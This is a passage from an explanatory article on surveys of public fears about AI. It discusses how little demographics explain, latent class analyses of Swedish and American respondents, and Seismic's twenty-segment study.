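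In Anthropic's interviews, Western Europeans raised surveillance much more often than East Asians did, so the similarity between regions is limited. The Melbourne survey is good evidence that fears about AI extend beyond a few countries, but it can't show that people everywhere imagine the same chain of events leading to catastrophe.

### How much a 12-point gap explains

A real difference between groups may still explain little of the variation among individuals. Pew found that 29% of American men and 17% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally. If the two groups are the same size, the average is 23% and each group is 6 points from it, so the variance between groups is 0.06², or 0.0036. When 23% of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the total variance is 0.23 × 0.77, or about 0.177. Sex therefore explains about 2% of the variation in answers, despite the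 12-point gap.

Group membership explains far more on some questions. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans opposed letting the military use AI to select targets. By the same calculation, party explains about 20% of the variation in answers among Democrats and Republicans. Group membership thus predicts views much better on a question that already divides the parties than on AI in general.

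To check that national differences were real, Dong and colleagues created 20 artificial "countries", each made up of 500 people drawn at random from the whole sample. The variance between the averages of these artificial countries was between 1.0 and 4.2, depending on the job. For the real countries it was between 13.2 and 37.1, far more than chance would produce.

The same figures show how much people within a country disagree. The variance of an average of 500 people is the variance between individuals divided by 500, so a typical value of about 2 for the artificial countries implies a variance of roughly 1,000 between individuals. The variance between real countries is only about 1% to 4% of that. Two strangers from the same city will usually differ in their fear of AI by much more than the average Indian and the average Japanese person do.

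Group differences can matter politically even if they explain only a small share of the variation in people's fears about AI, because governments respond to averages and a few percentage points can decide a referendum. But we can't assume we know what someone fears from their gender or where they live.

### Groups that cut across age and party

Some researchers ignore demographic labels at first and look for people who give similar answers. For example, each respondent could be a dot on a chart, placed further right the more they worry about jobs and higher the more they trust the government. If the dots form clumps, software can find them without knowing anyone's age or party. A retired miner and a 20-year-old art student could be in the same clump if they gave similar answers. Researchers then check whether any clump has unusually many women, graduates or Republicans.

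Nobody can draw the chart for more than a few questions, so researchers use methods such as latent class analysis. The software starts with a random guess at each group's typical answers and calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group. It then uses those probabilities to revise its guess, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) applied this method to expectations similar to pathways to catastrophe. They invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedes and received 1,026 responses between June and October 2024. Overall, 41% expected AI to cause a very large rise in unemployment, 39% expected it to severely damage democracy, and 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control.

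The analysis found three groups. "Optimists", at 47% of the sample, mostly expected medical breakthroughs and higher living standards, with little harm. "Sceptics", at 11%, expected little change, good or bad. The researchers call the remaining 42% "ambivalents" because 81% of them expected medical breakthroughs. The name understates their pessimism, since 70% expected mass unemployment, 69% severe damage to democracy and 65% uncontrollable machines.

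People who hold one of these expectations tend to hold the others. If the expectations were unrelated, about 5% of Swedes would hold all three (0.41 × 0.39 × 0.34). Under the three-group model, nearly a third of the ambivalents do (0.70 × 0.69 × 0.65), which is over 13% of all Swedes. Many people who name only job loss in a survey may therefore also expect AI to escape control.

The Swedes also tended to expect mass unemployment sooner than uncontrollable machines. About two-thirds of those who predicted mass unemployment expected it within ten years, compared with a little over a quarter of those who predicted uncontrollable machines. This is consistent with job loss coming early in the chain and loss of control later, but the survey had no question on whether one would cause the other.

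Education was the strongest predictor of group membership. Compared with other Swedes, people with post-secondary education had 1.69 times the odds of being optimists rather than ambivalents. If the less-educated Swedes in those two groups were evenly split, the more educated would be about 63% optimists and 37% ambivalents, so many educated people would still expect disaster. Age had no significant overall effect. Men had higher odds than women of being ambivalents rather than optimists, the reverse of what the American surveys would suggest.

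Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, used the same method on 5,255 Americans whom Pew had surveyed in August 2024. Pew asked them about six harms (bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job loss) and, more generally, about excitement, trust and regulation.

| Group | Share of adults | Typical answer about the six harms |
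|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, often not too concerned or not at all |

Age, sex, race, education, income, party, ideology and region were, even together, weak predictors of which group a person belonged to. The model's pseudo-R² was 0.025, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing from the groups' sizes and 1 means perfect prediction. Sex was the strongest predictor of being in the least concerned group, but the results imply that only about 14% of men were in it, compared with 7% or 8% of women. When the researchers analysed Republicans and Democrats separately, they found much the same four groups in each party.

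Most people in the table seem to have given roughly the same answer to all six questions, which suggests that the groups differ only in how worried they are, although Rafe and colleagues argue that they also differ in kind. The alarmed group also saw speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel as more serious problems than the less concerned groups did. This fits a general tendency to worry, or to choose strong answers, better than it fits a distinct idea of how AI will go wrong. The analysis therefore shows that demographics poorly predict Americans' level of concern, but it can't show that they predict imagined pathways equally poorly.

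Software will divide people into groups whether or not the public falls into any. The University of South Carolina researchers split Americans at the median score, which puts about half of people on each side whatever they think. They labelled 46.9% "AI-skeptical" and 44.9% "AI-exposed", meaning optimistic. Their summary describes a polarised public, although most scores were near the middle.

Latent class analysis is more careful, but researchers still have to choose the number of groups. Rafe and colleagues' main measure of fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most they tried. They chose four partly because the five-group version included a group with only 1.5% of the sample. An earlier American study they cite found five groups, using questions about benefits as well as risks.

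Seismic divided respondents much more finely, into 20 segments. Respondents in its five countries used sliders to place themselves between opposing statements in 15 pairs about AI and the world at large. Trippenbach and colleagues first combined questions that people tended to answer alike, so that five similar questions wouldn't count five times. They then looked for clusters of respondents, letting the clusters differ in size and shape, and assigned each person to the most likely one. They settled on 20 clusters using a statistical measure that penalizes complexity.

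They singled out five segments whose members were more likely than most people to take civic action and either worried about some aspect of AI or felt their jobs were exposed to it. They recommended two of these to campaigners, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians". Both names describe an outlook that people of either sex and almost any age could hold.

With about 10,000 respondents, the average segment has 500 members, or about 100 in each country. That gives a margin of error of about 10 points for one segment in one country, which is too wide to tell whether Polish World Guardians fear the same things as French ones. The statements also covered much more than AI, so two people could be in the same segment because they agree about politics, even if they expect quite different disasters.
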